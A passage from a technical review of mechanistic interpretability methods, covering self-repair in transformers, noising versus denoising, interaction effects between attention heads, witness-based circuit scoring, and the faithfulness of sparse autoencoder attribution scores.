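To measure a layer's direct effect, they converted the vector it adds at the last token to logits with the model's own final matrix, keeping the normalisation factor at its usual value. This excludes paths through later MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had counted as direct. To measure the layer's total effect, they replaced its output with outputs from 15 other prompts and let all later layers respond. This "total effect" is what earlier sections called a removal effect, because the cause is the layer rather than the prompt.

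For most layers and prompts, removing a layer's output did less damage than its direct effect suggests, even though removal can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18 in one prompt, the attention output of layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the top word also lowered it less. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

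They measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect of the removed attention layer predicted the compensation best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation there came from MLPs that lowered the logit less than before, so it resembles the response of head 10.7 more than that of the backup heads.

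McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They say this disproves Wang and colleagues' guess that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, but it shows only that self-repair can arise without it. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda extended the study to single heads and ordinary text, using several families of models and up to a million tokens. For many heads in the later layers, removing the head had a smaller effect than its direct effect, because later components compensated for the loss. This compensation was noisy, and for the same head it could be almost absent at one word and exceed the original loss at another.

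Some of the compensation for removing a head doesn't involve any other component. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, of which the head directly supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining 9.5 grow by 2%. The new logit is 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

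### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these results to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together and either alone would have broken it, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so a test that removes only her throw shows no effect. Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

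Under preemption, we can still detect Suzy's throw by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we then remove her throw, the bottle survives. Path patching similarly freezes later heads, which revealed the three name movers even though removing all of them barely changes the answer. Mueller writes that removing single components would also reveal the preempting cause, but this is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. Results from Chinchilla and from ordinary text suggest that this is usually the case.

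Freezing doesn't help with overdetermination, because Billy's rock also hit the bottle. We have to remove both throws, or start with neither and add one, just as we would with two redundant attention heads. So Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones, and testing components in groups. A large model has too many groups to test them all, so he suggests a greedy search like the one Vig and colleagues used for gender bias.

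In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and noted that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a possible case in Pythia-14M, a very small model. Two heads in the same layer attend to the words that settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Early in training, removing both heads did far more damage to that layer's representations than removing either one. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so neither could have responded to the loss of the other. But removing both would also do more damage than removing one if their contributions only added up, so this is weak evidence of overdetermination. By the end of training, removing one of the heads did nearly as much damage as removing both.

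### Compensation in the intact model

Two papers from 2026 suggest that much of what looks like repair is already happening before anything is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones.

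When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer therefore also removes the need for some of the correction, so the measured loss is smaller even though no other component takes over. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain its backup heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general consists of opposition that is already present and that removal releases. They returned to GPT-2 small and shifted name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from their clean values to their values in a prompt with the two names swapped. At each step, they measured the contributions of ten heads in the two layers above. If a head switched on only after a large enough shift, its contribution would stay the same at first and then jump.

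For seven of the ten heads, the contribution instead rose roughly in a straight line as the name movers' signal weakened. The line for 10.7 was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two heads hardly responded. The last, 11.10, followed a curve, which straightened when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name movers.

They found similar lines in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Of 81 units downstream of the neurons that carry most of the verdict, 68 responded reliably. As the signal from those neurons weakened, 52 of these units contributed more to the correct verdict and the other 16 contributed less. Curves fitted the measurements better than straight lines, but a gradual response of either shape is evidence against the units acting as an emergency switch.

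A gradual rise doesn't show that a head was opposing the answer beforehand, because a head that slowly takes over produces the same upward line. Path patching in the intact model shows that head 10.7 did oppose the answer, by lowering the logit of "Mary". Most of the backup heads were already adding a little to the right answer, so "taking over" still describes them better than "releasing opposition".

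## The same circuit measured in both directions: interaction effects between components

Wang and colleagues found the heads that complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by noising, which puts corrupted values into a clean run. Meng and colleagues had located facts about the Space Needle by denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warned in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions can pick out different components of the same circuit.

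### What restores a behaviour and what breaks it

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a behaviour needs two components together (an AND gate), as a gas grill needs both gas and an igniter, only noising can detect them individually. If either component is enough (an OR gate), only denoising can. In a transformer, a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and a head with a backup behaves like part of an OR gate.

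Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising either word's embedding, the head, or the neuron destroys the answer, so noising reveals all four parts. Denoising restores the answer only when applied to the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the results of the earlier steps.

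A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that all the relevant information passes through. This set can omit every earlier step. Path denoising can also leave out part of the circuit. Denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore "Prize", but to keep "Prize" while noising everything else, the experimenter must also leave the path from the head to the neuron clean.

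The choice of corrupted prompt matters in both directions. For the sentence about Mary and John, replacing only the second "John" with "Alice" tests how the model detects a repeated name. Changing all the names also tests how it stores and copies them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model, partly because such changes reduce the tendency of denoising to show too few components and of noising to show too many. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

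Denoising can also mislead when the outcome is a logit difference, because the corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model, making its predictions more even, then raises the logit difference as if it had restored something. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement between the directions to classify connections. It adds a third type, the adder, whose inputs contribute separately. Connections that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both belong to adders. The two tests must be equally strict, because a higher threshold in one makes some adders look like AND or OR gates.

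They also proved that the smallest circuit able to reproduce a behaviour needs just one connection from each OR gate. A search that rewards small circuits therefore favours discarding the others, which act as backups. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every connection in the OR gates, but only one from each AND gate.

### Four runs for one head

Real heads are rarely all-or-nothing. In their study of multiple mediators, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how far the two directions disagree. For each head they used four runs:

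| | Head has its clean value | Head has its corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | A, the ordinary clean run | B, the noised run |
| Corrupted prompt | C, the denoised run | D, the ordinary corrupted run |

With each letter standing for the logit difference in that run,

isolation score (denoising) = C − D

removal effect (noising) = A − B

interaction = A − B − C + D

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the third, so the removal effect is always the isolation score plus the interaction. This interaction is the one in VanderWeele's decomposition, with the prompt as the treatment and the head as the mediator.

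Putting the clean output of head 9.9, the strongest name mover, into a run with three unrelated names raises the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one by 2.575. Removing that output from a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. The interaction is −2.281, so the head adds far less when the rest of the model has also processed the clean prompt.

### Distance and curvature

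Information from the prompt can reach later layers without passing through the chosen head, along the residual stream and through the other heads in its layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the bypass. Later layers receive the sum of the bypass, r, and the head's output, h. If f is the function that turns this sum into a logit difference, and a prime marks a corrupted value, then

interaction = f(r + h) − f(r + h′) − f(r′ + h) + f(r′ + h′)

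Suppose that r and h are single numbers, that both are 0 when corrupted, and that f squares its input. With a clean head output of 2 and a clean bypass of 3, the isolation score is 4 and the removal effect is 25 − 9 = 16, so the interaction is 16 − 4 = 12. If the head's clean output is 1 instead, the interaction is 16 − 9 − 1 = 6. Halving the bypass to 1.5 as well reduces the interaction to 3.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved the general version, in which the changes in h and r are vectors:

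interaction = (change in h)ᵀ × (average curvature of f) × (change in r)

The curvature here is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore at most the product of the lengths of the two changes and the greatest curvature in that region. A large change need not produce a large interaction. If the later layers just add the effects of the head and the bypass, the interaction is zero no matter how large the changes are.

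They tested how distance affects the interaction by moving the outputs of six heads in steps from their clean to corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

They then ranked all attention heads twice for each of several tasks, once by isolation score and once by removal effect. One task, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32.

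| Task | What the corruption changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Singular to plural, or the reverse | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Completing with the right name | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of the first year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Completing with the right name | All names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
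| Completing with the right name | All names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of the first year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar in meaning the clean and corrupted prompts are. That can't simply mean how much text changes, because the Greater-Than prompts differ in only two digits. Their formula suggests that the pattern is better explained by how far the change moves the model's activations and how nonlinearly later layers respond. The correlations also include the order of the many heads that hardly matter, so they don't directly measure how much the rankings disagree about the important ones.

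### Heads that each direction misses

The name circuit is a good test because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do, partly by removing whole groups of them. The scores below are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompt in each pair has three new names. The head with the highest score of the 144 has rank 1.

| Head | Group | Isolation score | Interaction | Removal effect | Rank by isolation | Rank by removal |
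|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
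| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.6 shows the clearest drop under noising. It has the second-highest isolation score, but removing it improves the answer, so someone who looked only at removal effects would class it as harmful. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also fall, from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

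Denoising has the opposite problem. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all rank in the top 26 by removal effect, but only head 5.5 ranks that high by isolation score. These heads help signal which name occurs twice. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the signal there can't help the name movers choose between them. But a name mover's clean output carries the name "Mary" itself and works even when every other head has processed the corrupted prompt.

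Heads that depend on other heads score almost zero when everything else is corrupted. An isolation score near zero can therefore mean either that a head does nothing or that the components it depends on are corrupted. Only the removal effect distinguishes the two.

Swapping the two names is a milder corruption that nearly eliminates the interactions and makes the rankings agree, but it doesn't solve the problem, because all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 in both rankings. The three-name prompts reveal these heads because those prompts create the interaction.

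For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the isolation score also varied so much between prompts that its standard deviation exceeded the size of its average. With 1,000 pairs, the averages are quite precise, but they are a poor guide to a head's score on any one prompt.

### Removing several heads together

When an experimenter removes two heads together, the loss is the sum of their separate removal effects plus a cross-interaction:

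joint removal effect = effect of removing the first + effect of removing the second + cross-interaction

For larger sets, every group of two or more adds a term, as in the Möbius transform. If a cross-interaction is positive, each head matters more once the other is gone, as with a backup, and if it is negative, each matters less, as with two steps in a chain. These signs are the reverse of those for AND and OR gates in the four-run formula because the starting point is now the clean run.

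Cross-interactions were negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeat. The largest was between heads 8.6 and 5.5, where the effect of removing both was 0.503 smaller than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This is consistent with head 5.5 supplying information that head 8.6 passes on.

Not all the backup heads became more important when the three name movers were removed. The effect of removing head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24). But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which copy names much as name movers do, mattered about as much with the name movers as without them. Their negative interactions with the model as a whole had made them look like backups. These results may differ from earlier ones partly because Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages,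 whereas this experiment used outputs from a second prompt.

The harm done by the negative name movers also depends on other heads. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the effects of removing heads 10.7 and 11.10 shrink by about half, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41.

MLPs interact in the same way. On the Greater-Than task, removing the second MLP of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and removing the third lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum, so the two seem to overlap in function. The third and fourth MLPs also seem to overlap, although earlier researchers had described the fourth as relying on the third, which should have made the joint loss smaller than the sum.

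The oddest result comes from removing the whole circuit:

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head does less damage than removing only the circuit, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one once the circuit is removed. Removing them as well recovers 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

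Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which they measure by corrupting everything outside the circuit and seeing how much of the behaviour is left. The loss in that test is the removal effect of the outside heads, 1.44 here, so it includes their interactions with the circuit. Researchers can't use this loss to predict the effect of removing the circuit itself.

### Why compiled toy models hide the problem

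Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose circuits they already know. The tool Tracr makes such models by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or pair of inputs in 99 of 129 Tracr programs from a public benchmark. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

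Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can therefore arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with another variable that the corruption also changes, for example by comparing two counts. Trained models don't have this separation, so a method that scores components one at a time can do perfectly on Tracr's compiled models and still misrank the name movers in GPT-2.

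### Reporting interactions instead of removing them

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against subtracting the interaction and ranking heads by isolation score, since that ranking would miss the heads that detect the repeated name. They propose reporting the interaction as a result in its own right, as epidemiologists do. Their example is a Finnish study of stomach infections, in which drinking alcohol was associated with more infection among younger people and less among older ones. A single average effect would hide this difference between age groups, which is the most useful finding.

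The sign and size of a head's interaction give some information about its role. In GPT-2 small, all three name movers have negative interactions, and all the heads that detect the repeated name or carry that signal have positive ones. But the negative name movers also have positive interactions, even though they relate to the S-inhibition heads quite differently than the induction heads do. Each interaction is between one head and everything else at once, so it can't show which other head is responsible.

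Interpreting these values also required the labels that Wang and colleagues had already assigned to the heads by hand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge this and expect interactions to be harder to interpret in models where functions are more spread out. Still, the case for measuring in both directions seems strong. It takes twice as many runs, but a large gap between the two scores is a reason not to rely on either alone.

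### Starting from a known circuit

Finding out which heads interact is harder, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of at least three. One shortcut is to start with heads already known to matter. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove a set of such heads and measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. In the terms used here, this increase is the sum of all cross-interactions between the head and the members of the removed set. The method takes two runs per head and doesn't require a search through combinations.

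Gong and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small by setting heads' outputs to zero. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. When they ranked heads by how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed, a randomly chosen backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the growth was specific to the name movers.

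The 94% partly reflects how the backups were labeled. Wang and colleagues chose them by looking for heads with a noticeable effect after the name movers were removed, which is close to what the new method measures. In a more independent check, adding the highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups roughly halved a measure of its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. The method also needs someone to supply the first set, which is the main obstacle in a model nobody has studied.

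The weights may help locate units that compensate when a neuron's signal weakens. In their experiments with true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction an important neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions later units read. The better the two aligned, the more strongly the later unit responded when the neuron's signal weakened, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in four models. However, alignment predicted the later unit's ordinary effect about as well, so it may identify units that matter for the task in general rather than units that compensate.

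### Pinning some facts in place

Another approach comes from actual causality, the study in philosophy and computer science of what caused a particular event. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. It would also have rejected her if her credit had been good, because it would never have checked. Changing either fact alone makes no difference, though her gender is plainly the reason she was rejected.

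The theory solves this by holding fixed a fact about what actually happened. Alice did not fail a credit check, because she never had one. If we hold that fixed, her gender makes a difference, because a man who hadn't failed a credit check would have got the loan. The fact held fixed is called a witness. In the puzzle about Suzy and Billy, the witness is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

Joseph Halpern's standard version of the theory requires checking whether any set of witnesses reveals a dependence, and the number of sets doubles with each added variable. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over randomly chosen sets, which gives a graded score and lets the analyst control the amount of computation. But if only one set in a thousand reveals that a factor matters, that set will barely affect the average, and a small sample will probably miss it. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that,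 under certain conditions, the exact score is positive for all actual causes and nothing else, but a sample may still fail to detect some of them.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. Each draw divides the model's components into three groups. The experimenter corrupts the first group, pins some later components at the values they have in the clean run, and lets the rest respond as usual. The score for one draw is

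clean output − output with the chosen set corrupted and the witnesses pinned

Averaging this over many draws gives the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). A denoising version starts from the corrupted prompt and pins witnesses at their corrupted values.

In the earlier example of self-repair, removing the first head reduced performance by 0.5 when the later head could respond and by 2 when it was frozen. If half of the draws freeze the later head, the average reduction is 1.25.

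On the name circuit, this reversed the order of the two groups. With ordinary removal effects, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The new order is consistent with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the name movers contribute most to the intact model's output.

Path patching gives a similar result by freezing all other heads. Freezing different subsets of heads and averaging the results is meant to be less drastic, since freezing later heads also blocks real effects that pass through them. An induction head influences the answer only through the S-inhibition heads and name movers, so its measured effect is zero whenever the subset includes all of them. Much like the isolation score, freezing improves the measurement for heads that have backups but worsens it for heads that work through others.

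### Learning which sets to test

Averaging over random sets still takes many runs per head. The same paper therefore introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. (In computer science, a junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.) Every head has an inclusion logit, a number that determines how likely the method is to draw it, and all heads start equal. Each training step then works as follows:

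1. Take a batch of prompt pairs. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to every logit and keeping the k highest.
2. If the experimenter wants witnesses, choose some later heads at random for each set and pin them.
3. Run the model with each set corrupted and measure the removal effect.
4. Use gradients to adjust the logits, so that sets with large effects become more likely.

A head is either in a set or out of it, so membership can't be differentiated. JuntaLearner therefore treats membership as continuous when it computes the gradient, but still runs the model with the actual set.

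The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 for GPT-2 small. Large sets have a good chance of containing both a head and its backup, so the pair's joint effect becomes visible. Smaller sets then help to separate the heads that matter from those that were only in the same sets. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compare this to finding one odd ball among twelve in three weighings, which also works by weighing smaller and smaller groups.

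The final ranking uses the sum of the gradients from all the steps rather than the logits, because the training procedure moves every logit at about the same speed, so the logits don't show how large each effect was. Before summing, the method scales each step and limits the influence of any single one. The paper describes these corrections as engineering choices, so the ranking isn't guaranteed to match the WISE scores. To form a circuit, researchers take as many of the top-ranked heads as they want.

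A simpler version skips the training. It draws random sets of heads and compares the average effect of sets that contain a given head with that of sets that don't. The comparison uses only sets of the same size, because larger sets do more damage whichever heads they contain. This version is too slow for large models.

### Keeping the circuit or removing it

Two of the scores in *Slaying the Hydra* correspond to the two basic tests, applied to a whole circuit. With Y for the average output,

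faithfulness = (Y with only the heads outside the circuit corrupted − Y with all heads corrupted) / (Y clean − Y with all heads corrupted)

kill = (Y clean − Y with only the circuit corrupted) / (Y clean − Y with all heads corrupted)

Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the clean output, and kill is 1 if removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every head. Inserting the figures for the 26-head name circuit gives a faithfulness of 0.61 and a kill score of 1.29. So the circuit is more than enough to destroy the behaviour but far from enough to reproduce it. (The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported isn't comparable, since they used averages as the corruption.)

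A high kill score can come from damage to parts that many tasks need. The third score, net, therefore subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. The paper averages scores across circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which favours methods that do well with very few heads. It gives no extra credit for scores above 1.

Such choices can reverse a comparison. One summary measure, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from almost nothing to the whole model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out two flaws in it. Half of the scale consists of circuits with more than half of the model's components, so even a random ranking gains about 0.25 of area from that half. A circuit can also score above 1 by favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for example by leaving out heads that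 oppose that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda had called such negative components an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, learns a ranking of components. At each step it picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k highest-ranked components, mostly corrupts the rest, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. It therefore learns from the effect of keeping a set of components, whereas the isolation score measures the effect of keeping a single feature. MAttr ranked first on a public benchmark with a CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next method. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so most of the 5.6 must come from circuits that overshoot the model.

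### How much the sets and witnesses help

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks in three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are the averages over the 15 combinations, with the lowest net score in the last column:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
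| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Removal effects of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| A gradient approximation to these (EAP) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The first row overstates JuntaLearner's advantage, because the researchers tried between 24 and 76 settings for each combination and picked the ones with the best results. In the second row, which is the fairer comparison, JuntaLearner does barely better than scoring heads one at a time. Although interactions cause trouble in the name circuit, ignoring them seems to make rankings of heads only slightly worse on average.

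JuntaLearner is much faster than exact scoring on large models. On the slowest task for Llama, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while scoring all 1,024 heads exactly took 97 minutes. Its training time depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact scoring.

Training on shrinking sets of heads beat training on single heads for all three scores in all three models, which the paper calls the "clearest sign" that sets matter. But these gains are estimates from a statistical model of the training runs, and each was less than one standard deviation above zero. Their consistent direction is some evidence, but weaker than nine independent results would be, because the comparisons share models and runs.

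Pinning witnesses gave worse results. Pinning all eligible heads lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama, while in Qwen3 it improved the net score but lowered the other two. One likely reason is that pinning also blocks heads that act through later heads. Another is that testing a set containing both a head and its backup already measures their joint effect, so a witness adds less. The single settings in the second row of the table pin no witnesses, so those results come only from testing sets of heads.

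Whether JuntaLearner or MAttr does better depends on the test. JuntaLearner with one setting per model scored higher on kill in 12 of the 15 combinations and on net in 13, while MAttr scored higher on faithfulness in 8. On the public benchmark, JuntaLearner also did better on kill and net, and MAttr recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits. This is expected because MAttr trains by keeping a set and corrupting everything else, while JuntaLearner trains by corrupting the set itself.

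Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ran JuntaLearner only once per combination on that benchmark, without tuning. Their main experiments cover only attention heads, although the Greater-Than results show that MLPs interact as well. Including MLPs would complicate the scores, since corrupting only the first MLP in GPT-2 small destroys performance on every task they tried.

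## Sparse autoencoder features: do attribution scores match interventions?

Attention heads and neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so a high score for one of them doesn't show what information the model used. Sparse autoencoders offer smaller units that are easier to label, but they can give each layer tens of thousands of features, too many to test individually on every prompt. Researchers therefore estimate the features' effects with attribution scores, and in 2026 several groups checked such scores against real interventions.

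### An activation as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is on this input, and b is a constant vector. The error term ε is whatever the sum misses. Training penalises large errors and high total activity, so only a few features are active at once.

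In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had entries. Crowdworkers rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons. The error terms still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

To keep feature i clean and corrupt the rest, an experimenter changes the activation vector in the corrupted run to

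x (corrupted) + [fᵢ (clean) − fᵢ (corrupted)] vᵢ

The resulting change in the output is the feature's isolation score. To measure the removal effect, the experimenter starts from the clean vector and makes the opposite change.

In this formula the error term keeps its corrupted value. That seems right for an isolation score, because a clean error term could restore part of the answer by itself. Some researchers instead drop the error term and pass only the reconstruction to later layers. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that the comparison run must then drop it too. Otherwise the measured effect mixes the effect of removing the feature with that of replacing the activation with its reconstruction.

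If the error term is dropped, even a matched comparison measures the feature's effect in an altered model. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia's performance. They kept the error terms and scored each one as an additional component.

### Estimating thousands of effects at once

An exact test takes one run per feature. Marks and colleagues used attribution patching, which replaces these runs with a gradient:

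estimated effect = (gradient of the output with respect to fᵢ in the clean run) × (fᵢ corrupted − fᵢ clean)

Running the model once on each input and computing gradients once gives an estimate for every feature in the model. Marks and colleagues call the quantity they estimate an indirect effect, after Pearl, but they put corrupted values into a clean run, so in the terms used here it is the removal effect with its sign reversed. Multiplying the gradient in the corrupted run by the clean value minus the corrupted one would estimate the isolation score.

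Attribution patching's estimate is exact if the output is linear in the feature's activation fᵢ, but it can be wrong otherwise. Suppose the output rises by 2 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting the feature lowers the output by 2, but the slope at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the slope at ten equally spaced points between the two values. In this example, the slope is 2 at three of the points (0, 0.4 and 0.8) and zero at the other seven. The average is 0.6, so the estimated fall is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Using more points would bring the estimate closer to 2.

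In Pythia, attribution patching was accurate for most features, but it underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there. They take more compute because features in different layers can't be handled at the same time when one affects the other.

Marks and colleagues kept the features whose estimated effects passed a threshold, estimated the effects of the connections between them in a similar way, and called the result a sparse feature circuit. They tested this on grammatical agreement, such as choosing the verb after "The athlete that the managers like". Circuits with fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance from layer 2 onwards, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. That comparison overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because some of the components are error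 terms, each of which is a whole vector.

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to improve a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected its circuit and switched off the features that seemed irrelevant to the job. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for the group it classified worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The estimates had evidently identified features that the classifier relied on.

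### SHAP scores for GPT-2's features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) got much worse results in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They applied SHAP, a set of tools for computing or estimating Shapley values, to an autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The model's inputs were sentences from film reviews.

They trained a logistic regression on all the features at a sentence's last token, and a small neural network on 116 of them, to predict the sentence's sentiment. They then scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, which uses the slope at a single point. For the small network, the three methods' rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80.

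To measure the real effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table shows how well the small network's scores predicted these changes:

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its signed value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
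| Gradient×Input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Three methods can therefore give similar results that predict little about what happens when someone changes the features.

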